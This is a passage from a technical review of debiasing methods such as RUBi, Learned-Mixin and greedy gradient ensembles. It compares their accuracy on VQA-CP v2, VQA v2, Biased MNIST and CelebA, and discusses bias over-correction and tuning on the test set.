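Agrawal and colleagues also proposed a remedy, a new architecture that separates recognising what is in the image from working out what kind of answer the question calls for. It scored 6.3 points higher than the network it was based on when both were trained and tested on VQA-CP v2, and 3.8 points lower on VQA v2. Bias ensembles, which change the training loss rather than the architecture, often show the same trade-off.

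### RUBi: masking the main model's scores

Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019), in *RUBi*, attach a question-only branch to the main model during training. For each example, the main model produces a raw score for every candidate answer. The branch receives the same encoding of the question, without the image, and produces a mask: a number between 0 and 1 for every answer. The method multiplies each score by its mask value, converts the results to probabilities and measures the error. The full loss is

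CE(f × σ(n), a) + CE(c(n), a)

where CE is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, f is the main model's scores, n is the branch's output, σ is the function that turns this output into a mask, c is a small classifier, and a is the correct answer. The first term trains the main model and the branch together. The second trains the branch to answer from the question alone, so that it captures the bias. This second term leaves the question encoder unchanged, because the main model uses the encoder too.

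In an example from the paper, the question is "What color is the banana?" When the image shows a yellow banana, the mask raises the probability of "yellow" from 0.80 to 0.94, so the loss falls from 0.22 to 0.06 and the main model learns little. When the banana is green, the mask shifts probability towards the wrong answer, so the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.20 and the main model learns more.

RUBi multiplies raw scores, whereas a product of experts multiplies probabilities, so the earlier argument for why the bias divides out doesn't carry over exactly. Suppose the mask values are 0.8 for "yellow" and 0.2 for "green", and masked scores of 3 and 1 fit the training data. The main model's scores are then 3/0.8 = 3.75 and 1/0.2 = 5, so "green" scores higher without the mask. But masked scores of −1 and −3 give the same probabilities as 3 and 1, and they correspond to main-model scores of −1.25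 and −15, which strongly favor "yellow". The first term of the loss is the same in both cases, so it doesn't determine how much of the bias the main model keeps.

After training, the researcher discards the branch and the mask and uses the main model's unmasked scores.

### Learned-Mixin: a gate on the bias term

Clark and colleagues used a simpler bias-only model, which receives only the question type. Combining it with the main model in an ordinary product of experts barely helped, raising accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 39.18% to 39.93%. Reweighting the examples gave 40.06%. Learned-Mixin, which adjusts the influence of the bias-only model for each example, reached 48.69%.

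The adjustment is a gate g, a number that multiplies the logarithm of the bias-only model's probabilities. The combined prediction is

p ∝ p_m × p_b^g, with g = log(1 + e^(w·h))

where p_m and p_b are the main and bias-only models' probabilities, h is the last hidden layer of the main model, and w is a vector of weights learned during training. The formula for g keeps it above zero, so the ensemble cannot reverse the bias by giving it a negative weight. The loss is the error of the combined prediction. It trains the main model and w, while the bias-only model stays fixed. (Questions in VQA v2 can have several acceptable answers, so in practice the method makes a separate two-way decision about each answer.)

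By the same reasoning as for the product of experts, the best main model is

p_m ∝ P(Y|X) / p_b^g

Setting the gate g to 1 gives the product of experts, and setting it to 0 leaves all of the bias in the main model. If the main model is flexible enough to compensate, the combined prediction is equally accurate at any g, so the loss doesn't determine how much bias to remove.

Suppose an image favours "no" by odds of 20 to 1, and the question type favours "no" by 9 to 1. If the two are independent given the answer, the combined odds are 180 to 1. With a gate of 1, the main model divides these odds by 9 once and keeps 20 to 1, the odds from the image alone. With a gate of 2, it divides by 9 twice and keeps about 2 to 1. With a gate of 3, it favours "yes" by about 4 to 1, although the image favours "no".

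Clark and colleagues give examples of gates well above 1, such as 4.65 for "Is this a black bear?", where the usual answer, "no", was correct. The gate was 0.00 for "Is this a photo or painting?", where neither "yes" nor "no" could be correct. It was generally larger where the bias-only model was more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.77 on the test data. The comparison doesn't include a version with the gate capped at 1, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from dividing by the bias more than once.

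At test time, the researcher discards both the bias-only model and the gate.

### Learned-Mixin+H: a penalty that keeps the gate open

Sometimes the gate closes during training: g goes to zero, the main model absorbs the bias, and the ensemble is no better than standard training. Learned-Mixin+H discourages this by adding a penalty to the loss:

λ × H(p_b^g, rescaled to sum to one)

H is entropy, which is highest when the probabilities are equal, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the bias-only model gives two answers probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10, the entropy is 0.69 when the gate is 0, 0.33 when it is 1 and 0.07 when it is 2. The penalty therefore falls as the gate increases, including at gate values above 1.

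The penalty doesn't depend on whether the bias-only model is right. For one question beginning "What kind of", the bias-only model ranked "pizza" first, but the correct answer was "seagull". Learned-Mixin alone closed the gate completely, and adding the penalty raised its value to 1.89. For "What color is the door?", where the usual answer, "white", was correct, the penalty raised the gate's value from 0.87 to 4.32.

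At test time, Learned-Mixin+H discards the same parts as Learned-Mixin, because the penalty it adds is only a term in the training loss.

### Accuracy on VQA-CP v2 and VQA v2

Han and colleagues reran all three methods with the same main model, UpDn, which uses an object detector to pick out regions of the image. The figures below are percentages, averaged over four runs. The VQA v2 figures come from separate networks trained on that dataset.

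| Method | VQA-CP v2, all | Yes/no | Number | Other | VQA v2, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 39.8 | 43.1 | 12.0 | 45.8 | 63.6 |
| RUBi | 46.7 | 68.4 | 11.6 | 44.5 | 58.7 |
| Learned-Mixin | 49.1 | 72.4 | 14.5 | 46.4 | 63.5 |
| Learned-Mixin+H | 53.3 | 73.5 | 31.9 | 47.9 | 58.1 |

RUBi gained accuracy only on yes/no questions and lost a little on number and "other" questions. Learned-Mixin+H gained on all three types, but only 2.1 points on "other" questions, which ask about things like colours, objects and places. The averages imply that "other" questions make up a little over half of the test, so they contribute only about one point of Learned-Mixin+H's 13.5-point overall gain.

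The entropy penalty (last two rows) raised accuracy by 4.2 points on VQA-CP v2 and lowered it by 5.4 on VQA v2. Most of the gain was on number questions, where accuracy more than doubled. The largest loss was on VQA v2's yes/no questions, where accuracy fell from 81.2% to 72.6%. Han and colleagues suggest that methods with an entropy penalty over-correct the bias. The gate values fit this explanation, since the penalty strengthens the subtraction even where the bias-only model is useless. Some loss on VQA v2 would be expected even without over-correction, because the question type is a valid cue there. The most common answer to each type is right for 64.42% of yes/no questions.

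Without the penalty, Learned-Mixin was as accurate as standard training on VQA v2. The gate may have stayed nearly closed because the question type is less informative there than in VQA-CP v2. The main model would then have trained almost normally.

The amount of accuracy RUBi loses on VQA v2 depends on the main model. It lost 4.8 points in these reruns, but only 1.9 in the original paper, which used a different network. Accuracy on VQA v2's yes/no questions also varied widely across the reruns, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points.

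### Learning the reversal

Teney and colleagues argue in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* that most methods for VQA-CP exploit, by design or inadvertently, how the dataset was built. Their own program draws answers at random from the inverted training frequencies. It beat the published methods on yes/no questions and on number questions, where it scored 49.30%. It scored only 0.02% on "other" questions, because there are too many possible answers to guess from.

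They also took a network trained in the standard way and blocked its first choice of answer at test time. Accuracy on yes/no questions rose from 42.98% to 82.44%, higher than for any of the three ensembles, and accuracy on number questions rose from 12.18% to 27.63%. On questions held out from the VQA-CP training set, where the bias still holds, yes/no accuracy fell from 79.45% to 44.12%. Because blocking the first choice taught the network nothing new about images, a large gain on VQA-CP's yes/no and number questions is weak evidence that a method makes better use of the image.

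Some of RUBi's behaviour could also come from learning to favour answers that are less common in training. Cadene and colleagues looked at the question "Is this person skiing?", for which the answer is mostly "yes" in training and mostly "no" in the test. The standard network nearly always answered "yes", while the RUBi network answered "no" 80% of the time.

They also resampled the training questions so that every answer was equally common within each question type, which leaves no bias to follow or reverse. A network trained on the resampled questions got 61.55% of yes/no questions right, compared with 68.65% for RUBi. RUBi's higher accuracy might come from reversing the bias, but resampling also has few distinct examples to draw from when a question type has almost no training examples of the rarer answer.

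### Tuning on the test set, and retraining for VQA v2

VQA-CP has official training and test sets but no validation set, so many researchers have chosen their settings by test accuracy. This defeats the purpose of a test meant to simulate unknown conditions. Tuning on the test set matters more here than on an ordinary benchmark because the settings that work best on reversed frequencies can be very different from those that work best on the training distribution. Clark and colleagues tuned the entropy penalty on the test set, which they call an important caveat. The score of Learned-Mixin+H therefore shows what the penalty can achieve when the researcher already knows how the test differs from training.

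To check for side effects, most researchers train one network on VQA-CP and a second on VQA v2, and report the second network's accuracy as the in-distribution result. This check is also flawed, because yes/no answers are much more evenly balanced in VQA v2, so a method that reverses the training frequencies has less imbalance to reverse and does less damage.

Teney and colleagues demonstrated this with a simple regulariser that pairs each question with a random image and penalises the network for giving the answer that was correct for the original image. At one setting, it raised accuracy on the VQA-CP test from 38.82% to 55.37%, which is higher than Learned-Mixin+H's accuracy. A second network, retrained on VQA v2 with the same regulariser, lost only 2.7 points there, but the first network lost 10.5 points on held-out questions from its own training distribution.

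In the same way, the VQA v2 column in the table above could understate how much accuracy the ensembles lose. Learned-Mixin's loss of 0.1 points, for instance, is weak evidence of how the network that scored 49.1% would do on questions with VQA-CP's training frequencies.

Teney and colleagues recommend also testing the same network on 8,000 questions held out from the VQA-CP training set, and judging methods by their accuracy on "other" questions, where guessing rarely works. On "other" questions, a weaker setting of their own regulariser raised test accuracy from 43.95% to 45.99% but lowered held-out accuracy from 55.66% to 53.40%. They take this as a sign of some real improvement. The test gain of 2.04 points is close to Learned-Mixin+H's 2.1 points.

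### Correct and random visual cues

Another group of methods tries to reduce language bias by training the network to rely on the relevant parts of the image. HINT trains the network to be most sensitive to the regions people looked at when they answered the question, using maps of their attention. SCR penalises the network if the correct answer depends more on an unimportant region than on an important one. Both raise accuracy on VQA-CP v2 by eight to ten points.

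In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) tested whether the cues have to be correct. They replaced the importance scores with inverted ones, which highlighted the irrelevant regions, and with random ones. The standard network scored 40.1% on VQA-CP v2. HINT scored 48.2% with correct cues, 48.0% with inverted cues and 48.1% with random cues. SCR scored 49.1%, 49.2% and 49.1% respectively. Changing the random cues on every pass through the data made no difference. Networks trained on different cues were right and wrong on largely the same questions, with an overlap of about 90%.

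They propose that the extra loss interferes with fitting the training data, which weakens the network's tendency to give the usual answers. Accuracy on the training set fell from 84.0% to between 70% and 76%. They tested this explanation with a loss that pushes the scores of all answers, including the correct one, towards zero. With this loss applied to a fixed 1% of the training data and no visual cues, the network reached 48.9% accuracy on VQA-CP v2.

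HINT and SCR are not bias ensembles, so these experiments don't directly show why RUBi or Learned-Mixin improve accuracy. They do show that a network can gain about nine points, as much as with Learned-Mixin, without a model of the bias or better use of the image. Cadene and colleagues checked RUBi directly by training networks on an older version of the dataset and comparing the regions the networks attended to with those that people found relevant. RUBi barely changed the correlation, which went from 0.431 to 0.443 for their own network and from 0.449 to 0.446 for UpDn.

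The visual cues may have been too poor for a fair test of grounding. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) argues that training and test sets include many questions for which the network's input lacks the relevant visual information. In GQA, another dataset, it also found that the usual way of matching cues to objects by position marked an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, when only 2.6 were. Better cues might therefore outperform random ones, but this wouldn't change the finding that random cues are enough to produce the gains on VQA-CP v2.

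### The case for an extreme test

Researchers who use VQA-CP describe it as a diagnostic dataset whose answer frequencies are reversed on purpose. Han and colleagues say that such datasets amplify a particular bias to test how models generalise. Agrawal and colleagues argue that a network that answers for the right reasons should recognise a black object even if "white" was the most common colour in training. Changing the answer frequencies but not the kinds of images separates this ability from guessing, which an ordinary test cannot do.

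This is a good argument for using VQA-CP to detect reliance on the bias. The standard network answers only 43.1% of yes/no questions correctly, which is worse than random guessing and hard to explain unless the network relies on the answers that were common in training. But a high score doesn't show that the reliance has gone, because the shift is so extreme that learning the reversed frequencies improves accuracy by an unusual amount. Teney and colleagues still consider VQA-CP useful if researchers follow their recommendations, and they suggest that future benchmarks include several degrees and kinds of shift, so that no single reversal works on all of them.

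### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods still train question-only branches, but they don't necessarily subtract their predictions. *Language-Bias-Resilient Visual Question Answering via Adaptive Multi-Margin Collaborative Debiasing* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes MMCD, which trains the network to separate the correct answer from the others by a margin. The margin is larger for rare answers and also depends on the example's difficulty. A question-only branch and an image-only branch help measure the confidence used to set the margin, and the paper presents them partly as a safeguard against excessive correction. Adding MMCD to LXMERT, a pretrained vision-language model, improved performance by 18.29%. Larger margins for rare answers should help when those answers are common in the test, whether or not the network uses the image better.

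In *BayesVQA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead learn a random correction to the network's joint representation of question and image. The size of the correction and the weight of each example depend on how uncertain the prediction is. The method also trains a question-only branch and an image-only branch so that neither is much more confident than the corrected prediction. At test time, it discards the correction and uses only the original representation.

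BayesVQA scored 62.08% on VQA-CP v2 and 60.09% on VQA v2. The paper gives no VQA v2 score for standard training, but the UpDn network in Han and colleagues' reruns reached 63.6%, about 3.5 points more than BayesVQA. On VQA-CP v2, the improvement over UpDn was again much larger for yes/no questions (42.27% to 89.69%) and number questions (11.93% to 55.88%) than for "other" questions (46.05% to 49.66%).

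BayesVQA's yes/no scores suggest that it benefits from the reversed answer frequencies. It answered 89.69% of these questions correctly on VQA-CP v2 but only 77.73% on VQA v2. A method that ignored the usual answers should do about equally well on both, because the images and questions come from the same source. The comparison is imperfect because the two scores come from separately trained networks and the mix of questions differs. RUBi and Learned-Mixin+H don't show this sign of benefiting from the reversal, since each method's yes/no scores on the two datasets are within about a point of each other.

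Huang and colleagues also tested BayesVQA on VQA-CE, a benchmark that includes questions chosen so that the language bias is misleading. BayesVQA had the highest overall accuracy in their comparison, at 61.53%, but on the misleading questions it scored 33.12%, below two methods from 2023 that scored 34.80% and 35.01%. Its lead came from the benchmark's easy questions, where it scored 74.22% and the better of those two methods scored 68.21%.

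Tuning on the test set also seems to remain a problem. When Huang and colleagues varied one of BayesVQA's settings, accuracy on VQA-CP v2 ranged from 61.32% to 62.08%. The highest value is also the paper's main test result, and the range is wider than BayesVQA's 0.40-point lead over the next best method.

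## Coloured digits with one adjustable bias

*Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (Bahng, Chun and colleagues, 2019) introduced Biased MNIST, a dataset of coloured digits in which a researcher can change the strength of the bias while the task stays the same. The dataset avoids two limitations of VQA-CP v2, where the strength of the bias is fixed and a model can score highly by learning the bias backwards.

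### One background colour for each digit

MNIST has 60,000 small training images of handwritten digits. Bahng and colleagues gave each of the ten digits its own background colour. An image gets its digit's colour with probability ρ (rho) and one of the other nine colours otherwise. At ρ = 0.1 the colour carries no information about the digit, and at ρ = 1 it always identifies the digit. Most experiments use training sets with ρ from 0.99 to 0.999. At 0.999, only about 60 training images have a colour that doesn't match their digit.

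The test images have their own ρ. An in-distribution test uses the training value, and a test at 0.1 removes the bias. Han and colleagues also test at 0, where every digit has a wrong colour. Even then, learning to rule out the digit that matches the colour helps little, because it leaves nine others, and guessing among them would be right 11% of the time.

With standard training, Han and colleagues' main network, ResNet-18, scored about 99.8% on in-distribution tests at every bias strength. On wrongly coloured digits it scored 77.8% after training at ρ = 0.990, 53.8% at 0.995 and 10.4% at 0.999. In a run at 0.998, the conflicting images made up less than 1% of the data but more than 60% of the loss, and their share of the loss hardly fell during training. Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues suggest in *BAdd* that training gets stuck because a step that helps with the few conflicting images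 weakens the network's reliance on colour, which raises the loss on the many aligned images, so the next steps restore that reliance.

Bahng and colleagues say that a good bias-only model should capture the bias and nothing else that is useful for the task. Their bias-only model is a convolutional network whose filters are one pixel wide, so it can detect colours but not shapes. It scored 10.0% on the unbiased test, the same as guessing, at all four bias strengths they tried.

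### Learned-Mixin+H and RUBi on the digits

Bahng and colleagues compared two bias ensembles with standard training and with their own method, ReBias. ReBias also uses a bias-only model, but it penalises statistical dependence between the two networks' features instead of combining their predictions. The figures are percentages averaged over three runs, and all but the last column come from the unbiased test.

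| Training ρ | Standard | RUBi | ReBias | Learned-Mixin+H | Learned-Mixin+H, in-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.990 | 89.1 | 93.6 | 88.1 | 88.3 | 33.6 |
| 0.995 | 72.1 | 90.4 | 76.0 | 78.2 | 17.5 |
| 0.997 | 33.4 | 43.0 | 64.2 | 50.2 | 6.7 |
| 0.999 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 22.7 | 12.1 | 2.9 |

Learned-Mixin+H learned the reverse of the bias. After training at 0.997, it recognised only 6.7% of digits in an in-distribution test, where nearly all have their usual colour. Its unbiased score implies that it recognised about 55% of the digits with an unusual colour. It could evidently recognise many digits by shape, but had also learned that the digit suggested by the colour is almost never correct. This has little effect on the unbiased score, because only a tenth of the images in that test have the usual colour, and getting them all wrong lowers accuracy by at most ten points.

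Results for RUBi conflict. Chakraborty and Das (2021), in *RC2020 Report*, reran Bahng and colleagues' released code and found RUBi worse than standard training at bias strengths of 0.990, 0.995 and 0.997. At 0.997 it scored 35.5% on the unbiased test, against 48.6% for standard training. Sarridis and colleagues also report lower accuracy for RUBi than for standard training at all four strengths, but Han and colleagues found RUBi better at all three they tried. Its effect here may depend on implementation details.

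Chakraborty and Das then weakened the bias further. Standard training, RUBi and ReBias all scored between 96.5% and 96.9% on the unbiased test at ρ = 0.95, and between 98.2% and 98.5% at ρ = 0.85. With 3,000 or more conflicting images in the training set, the standard network already learns to classify digits by shape, so debiasing neither helps nor harms accuracy much. Chakraborty and Das caution that the task may be too simple for this result to hold on harder ones.

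### Letting the bias-only model fit first

Han, Wang and colleagues (2021) proposed a different explicit method in *Greedy Gradient Ensemble for Robust Visual Question Answering*, which they later generalised and tried on the digits. The method is greedy because the bias-only model fits as much of the data as it can, and the main model learns from what remains.

For each batch of images, the bias-only model first makes its predictions and trains on the correct labels. The method then computes the negative gradient of that model's loss, which shows how its score for each digit should change to reduce the loss. For the correct digit this is 1 − b, where b is the probability that the bias-only model gives it. For the other digits it is negative, and the method replaces it with zero. The main model trains on these numbers as its labels, so its target for the correct digit is 1 − b instead of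 1. If the researcher suspects several biases, the method uses several bias-only models in turn, each fitting what the earlier ones did not.

If m is the probability that the main model gives to the correct digit, its loss for one image is

−(1 − b) × log m

Clark and colleagues' reweighting baseline uses this same loss. With a single bias-only model, the greedy "ensemble" therefore only weights the examples and doesn't combine the two models' predictions.

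The loss can also be split in two. One part, −log m, is ordinary cross-entropy. The other subtracts b × (−log m), which measures how far the main model is from agreeing with the bias-only model about the correct digit. In their later paper, Han and colleagues put a factor λ in front of the second part:

−log m − λ × b × (−log m) = −(1 − λb) × log m

Setting λ to 0 gives standard training, and 1 gives the original greedy ensemble. The subtraction gives the main model some reward for disagreeing with the bias-only model. But because λb is never more than 1, the subtraction only weakens the push towards the right answer and never makes the loss favour a wrong one.

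### Raising λ during training

At λ = 1, an image has a weight of 0.001 if the bias-only model gives the correct digit a probability of 0.999, and a weight of zero if that probability is 1. At λ = 0.95, the weight can't fall below 0.05.

If ρ is 0.999, the aligned images have 999 times the total weight of the conflicting ones in standard training, because there are 999 times as many of them. With a well-calibrated bias-only model, this ratio falls to about 51 to 1 at λ = 0.95 and 1 to 1 at λ = 1. If the bias-only model is overconfident and assigns a probability of 0.99999 to the digit that usually has the image's colour, the ratio at λ = 1 is 1 to 100. This is lower than the 1 to 9 ratio in unbiased data, so the main model would learn to treat a colour as evidence against the digit that usually has it.

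Han and colleagues compared values of λ after training at ρ = 0.999:

| λ | All colours wrong (test ρ = 0) | Colours random (0.1) | In-distribution (0.999) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 9.0 | 16.2 | 99.9 |
| 1 | 68.3 | 71.3 | 91.4 |
| 0.95 | 58.8 | 63.4 | 100.0 |
| Rising from 0 to 1 | 67.0 | 70.2 | 99.6 |

The 8.5-point drop in in-distribution accuracy at λ = 1 is a case of bias over-estimation. Giving up colour as a valid cue can't explain a drop this large, because the same type of network reaches 98.8% on ordinary MNIST from shape alone. The network hadn't learned the reverse of the bias either, since it still did better when the colour was right than when it was wrong. The result at λ = 0.95 supports Han and colleagues' explanation that the network had too little data to learn from, because giving the confidently biased images a twentieth of their normal weight was enough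 to restore in-distribution accuracy. That change also lowered accuracy on wrongly coloured digits by 9.5 points.

The gradual schedule avoids most of that cost. It sets

λ = sin(πt / 2T)

where t is the current pass through the data and T is the total number of passes. λ is 0 at the start, 0.5 after a third of the training, 0.71 at the halfway point and 1 at the end. Every image therefore helps the network early on, while it is learning basic visual features, and the conflicting images dominate later. Calibrating the bias-only model, as Xiong and colleagues did for language inference, deals with the same problem by making b itself less extreme.

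In the main comparison, over four runs at ρ = 0.999, the schedule raised in-distribution accuracy from 86.8% to 99.3% and left accuracy on wrongly coloured digits at about 68%. At ρ = 0.995, however, it lowered accuracy on wrongly coloured digits from 91.3% to 83.9% and raised in-distribution accuracy by only 1.1 points. When Han and colleagues replaced ResNet-18 with a smaller network at ρ = 0.999, accuracy on wrongly coloured digits fell from 57.5% to 42.9%. The schedule therefore protects in-distribution accuracy but sometimes undoes much of the debiasing.

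### Digits with no colour, and a bias-only model that can read them

Han and colleagues also trained on the original MNIST, which has no colours and so no colour bias to remove. Standard training scored 98.8%. They tried three bias-only models: the network with one-pixel filters, a network that receives only the background, and a full copy of the main network. Using the full copy makes the method implicit, and they call this arrangement a self-ensemble.

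| Method | One-pixel filters | Background only | Full copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUBi | 98.9 | 98.7 | Failed |
| Greedy ensemble, λ = 1 | 98.6 | 98.8 | 93.9 |
| Greedy ensemble, rising λ | 99.1 | 99.1 | 98.9 |

The two restricted models did no harm. A model that can't tell the digits apart gives each a probability of about 0.1, so every image has a weight of about 0.9 and training is almost unchanged. A full copy learns to read the digits and soon gives the correct one a probability near 1 for almost every image, so the greedy ensemble at λ = 1 gives nearly all the training data a weight near 0. The 93.9% is an average over four runs with a standard deviation of 8.9 points, which would fit three runs near 98% and one near 81%. RUBi's accuracy kept falling during training, and Han and colleagues give no final score.

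The same contrast is larger on CIFAR-10, a balanced set of photographs in ten classes. Standard training scored 92.0%, and the self-ensemble scored 76.6% at λ = 1 and 92.0% with the gradual schedule. With a bias-only model that used only class frequencies, the greedy ensemble scored 92.5% even at λ = 1. On a version in which the rarest class had a hundredth as many examples as the most common, the class-frequency model raised accuracy from 66.6% to 71.4%, while the self-ensemble at λ = 1 lowered it to 44.7%. In these experiments, subtracting a bias that was absent did little harm unless the bias-only model could learn the task itself.

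A full copy works better when the bias is strong, because it then learns mostly colour. At ρ = 0.999, the self-ensemble raised accuracy on wrongly coloured digits from 10.4% to 38.7% at λ = 1 and to 43.8% with the gradual schedule, still well below the roughly 68% that the one-pixel model made possible. A full copy harmed RUBi even when there was a bias to remove. After training at ρ = 0.990, RUBi scored 27.4% on wrongly coloured digits, against 77.8% for standard training. RUBi with a self-ensemble also did worse than standard training on visual questions, scoring 37.5% on VQA-CP v2 and 55.1% on VQA v2 in the experiments of Han and colleagues.

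Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusing DeBias*, describe another weakness of training the second network on the full data. The network tends to memorise the few conflicting images within very few passes, and then predicts them as confidently as the aligned ones. With the greedy weighting, these conflicting images, which are the most useful, would lose their weight too. They instead train the second network only on synthetic images from a generator that has learned the bias, so it is never trained on the real conflicting images.

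Such remedies depend on the bias being strong. *Diffusing DeBias* assumes that at least about 95% of the training images fit the bias. *Unsupervised Learning of Unbiased Visual Representations* (2022) notes that when the bias is weak or absent, a network meant to capture it may represent the task instead. With a strong bias, stopping training early can be enough. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) looks for an unbiased subnetwork inside an ordinary network. It trains its bias-detecting network for a single pass, after which that network's predictions closely match the colours. Without colour labels, the method raised unbiased accuracy from 88.9% to 95.8% at ρ = 0.99 and from 66.1% to 90.4% at ρ = 0.997.

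Researchers who have colour labels can use BAdd, a method from Sarridis and colleagues. It trains a network to predict the colour and adds that network's features to those of the main network just before the final layer. Because that layer is linear, the colour features add to the raw scores, so BAdd is in effect a product of experts. After training, it drops the colour features and retrains the final layer. BAdd scored 91.7% on the unbiased test at ρ = 0.999, where Sarridis and colleagues list standard training at 11.8% and Learned-Mixin at 10.5%. They also report that BAdd does no harm when the bias is much weaker, because the added features then act as noise that the network learns to ignore. Combining models can therefore work on this dataset, even though Learned-Mixin fails.

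### Why over-estimation is worse for visual questions

The ten digits are about equally common in MNIST. The greedy ensemble reduces the weight of aligned images by about the same share for each digit, so the labels stay balanced. In VQA, the biased examples are mostly those with the most common answers, so reducing their weight changes how common each answer is in training and can reverse the answers' ranking by frequency.

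Suppose 90 of 100 questions of one type have the answer "yes". If the bias-only model gives "yes" a probability of 0.90, the greedy weights are 0.10 for each "yes" and 0.90 for each "no", so each answer has a total weight of 9. If the model is overconfident and gives "yes" 0.95, the totals are 4.5 for "yes" and 9.5 for "no", so "no" now has more weight. (The exact weights differ in VQA, where the network makes a separate decision about each answer.) Han and colleagues plotted the labels that the main model receives for questions beginning "is this", and found that the original imbalance had reversed.

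A test in an earlier paper by Han and colleagues shows how much of an apparent improvement can come from answer frequencies alone. They gave the main model only the image, so it could not learn a shortcut from the question. Learned-Mixin+H still raised its accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 33.2% to 43.7%, and lowered it on VQA v2 from 45.7% to 27.2%.

The greedy ensemble for VQA uses two bias-only models. One gives the answer frequencies for each question type, and the other is a network that sees the whole question. With the first alone, accuracy on VQA v2 fell by 1.0 point from the standard 63.8%. With both, it fell by about 4.6 points. The second model is supposed to fit only what the first doesn't, but both use the question, so they may subtract part of the same regularity twice.

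Raising λ gradually recovered most of the loss. The figures below are percentages from the later paper, averaged over four runs, with separate networks for the two datasets:

| Training | VQA-CP v2, all | Yes/no | Number | Other | VQA v2, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 39.8 | 43.1 | 12.0 | 45.8 | 63.6 |
| Greedy ensemble, λ = 1 | 57.0 | 87.0 | 26.0 | 49.4 | 59.5 |
| Greedy ensemble, rising λ | 59.4 | 88.2 | 38.1 | 49.8 | 62.2 |

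The schedule improved both scores, unlike on the digits at ρ = 0.995. Its gain of 4.0 points on "other" questions, where guessing rarely helps, is about twice that of Learned-Mixin+H, which suggests some real improvement. The yes/no score is less convincing because the repaired method answered 88.2% of yes/no questions correctly on VQA-CP v2 but only 79.3% on VQA v2, so it probably still benefits from the reversed frequencies, as BayesVQA seems to. Tuning on the test set is less of a concern than usual, at least in the choice of when to stop, because the earlier paper used the network from the last pass through the data instead of picking the one with the best test accuracy.

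Han and colleagues also argue that the greedy ensemble makes better use of the image. They measured visual grounding as how much more often the network attended to the relevant region when its answer was right than when it was wrong. In the earlier paper, this difference rose from about 4 points with standard training to about 15 with the greedy ensemble. But the share of right answers in which the network attended to the relevant region fell slightly, from 44.3% to 42.7%, while the share for wrong answers fell from 40.6% to 27.5%. The larger difference therefore shows that the network was less likely to attend to the relevant region and still answer wrongly, not that its right answers depended more on that region.

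### When every training image fits the bias

At ρ = 1, every training image has its digit's usual colour, and the greedy ensemble fails. A good bias-only model gives every correct digit a probability close to 1, so every image has the same weight, 1 − λ. For any fixed λ below 1, this is standard training with a smaller loss. At λ = 1, there is no loss to learn from. The gradual schedule starts with standard training and ends with no loss. Han and colleagues list the failure at ρ = 1 as one of the method's two main limitations. The other is that the method gains little when the bias-only model captures the bias poorly.

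No schedule for λ can solve this problem, the limit of reweighting that Clark and colleagues pointed out. Han and colleagues suggest working on the network's internal features instead, using the bias-only model to select which ones the main model should keep.

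## Digits with seven biases, and faces: methods that are not told the bias

The background colour was the only bias in the coloured digits, and the researcher knew about it. Photographs can contain several biases, including some nobody has noticed. Shrestha and colleagues, who define explicit methods as those with access to bias labels, tested seven debiasing methods on both kinds of problem. On digits with seven biases, the implicit method Learning from Failure was far more accurate than standard training, while the only bias ensemble tested was slightly less accurate on average. On photographs of faces with a single labelled bias, the ensemble was more accurate than standard training and Learning from Failure was less accurate.

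### Two datasets and one tuning rule

The digit dataset is also called Biased MNIST, but it differs from the one with coloured backgrounds. Each image is a three-by-three grid. One cell contains the digit the network has to recognise, and others contain distracting shapes. Seven features are correlated with the digit: the background colour, the digit's colour, its position, the shape of the distractors, their colour, a texture and the texture's colour. Each feature has a typical value for each digit. In training, it takes that value 70% of the time and one of nine others the rest. In the test, it takes the typical value only 10% of the time, so it carries no information about the digit.

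Each of these biases is much weaker than a background colour that matches the digit in 99% of images, but together they are strong. If the seven features vary independently, a program that ignored the digit's shape and guessed the digit associated with most of the features would be right on about 98% of the training images. Without one of the features, it would still be right on about 97%, so removing a single bias leaves a network with almost as good a shortcut as before.

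The face dataset is CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. The task is to predict whether a person's hair is blond and the bias is gender, so there are four groups. Blond men are scarce, and the labels are also unbalanced, with 5.7 times as many non-blond people as blond ones.

All methods were tuned for validation accuracy with all groups weighted equally. They all used ResNet-18 for the faces and a small convolutional network for the digits. The digit results are averages over three runs, but the face results come from single runs, so small differences in the face results mean little.

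### Learning from Failure

Nam and colleagues train a deliberately biased network alongside the main one. The biased network uses a loss called generalised cross-entropy:

(1 − p^q) / q

where p is the probability that the network gives to the right label, and q is a number between 0 and 1, set to 0.7 by default. As q approaches 0, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy, −log p. The gradient for each example is p^q times the ordinary gradient, so the network learns mostly from examples that it already gets right.

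Suppose the biased network gives the right label a probability p of 0.90 on a bias-aligned image and 0.01 on a bias-conflicting one. In standard training, the push towards the right label is 1 − p, which is 0.10 for the aligned image and 0.99 for the conflicting one. This loss multiplies the push by p^0.7, which changes the values to about 0.09 and 0.04. The push from the conflicting image was about ten times that from the aligned one, and is now less than half of it. Because a network learns an easy bias first, this loss reinforces the bias.

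The main network trains with ordinary cross-entropy, and each example has the weight

W = CE_b / (CE_b + CE_m)

where CE_b and CE_m are the cross-entropies of the biased and main networks on that example. The weight is close to 1 if the biased network does much worse than the main one, and close to 0 if it does much better.

Suppose 99 of every 100 images are aligned and the main network assigns the correct label a probability of 0.60 on all 100. If the biased network assigns it 0.99 on the aligned images, each has a weight of about 0.02. If it assigns 0.05 on the conflicting image, that image has a weight of about 0.85. The total weights are then 1.9 for the aligned images and 0.85 for the conflicting one, so the ratio between the two groups falls from 99:1 to roughly 2:1.

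The method needs the amplified bias to work. Nam and colleagues tested it on coloured digits, with 99% of the training images aligned, and it raised accuracy on an unbiased test from 50.3% to 74.0%. When they trained the biased network with ordinary cross-entropy instead, accuracy was 49.9%, no better than standard training, because that network had partly learned to recognise the digits.

### Spectral decoupling

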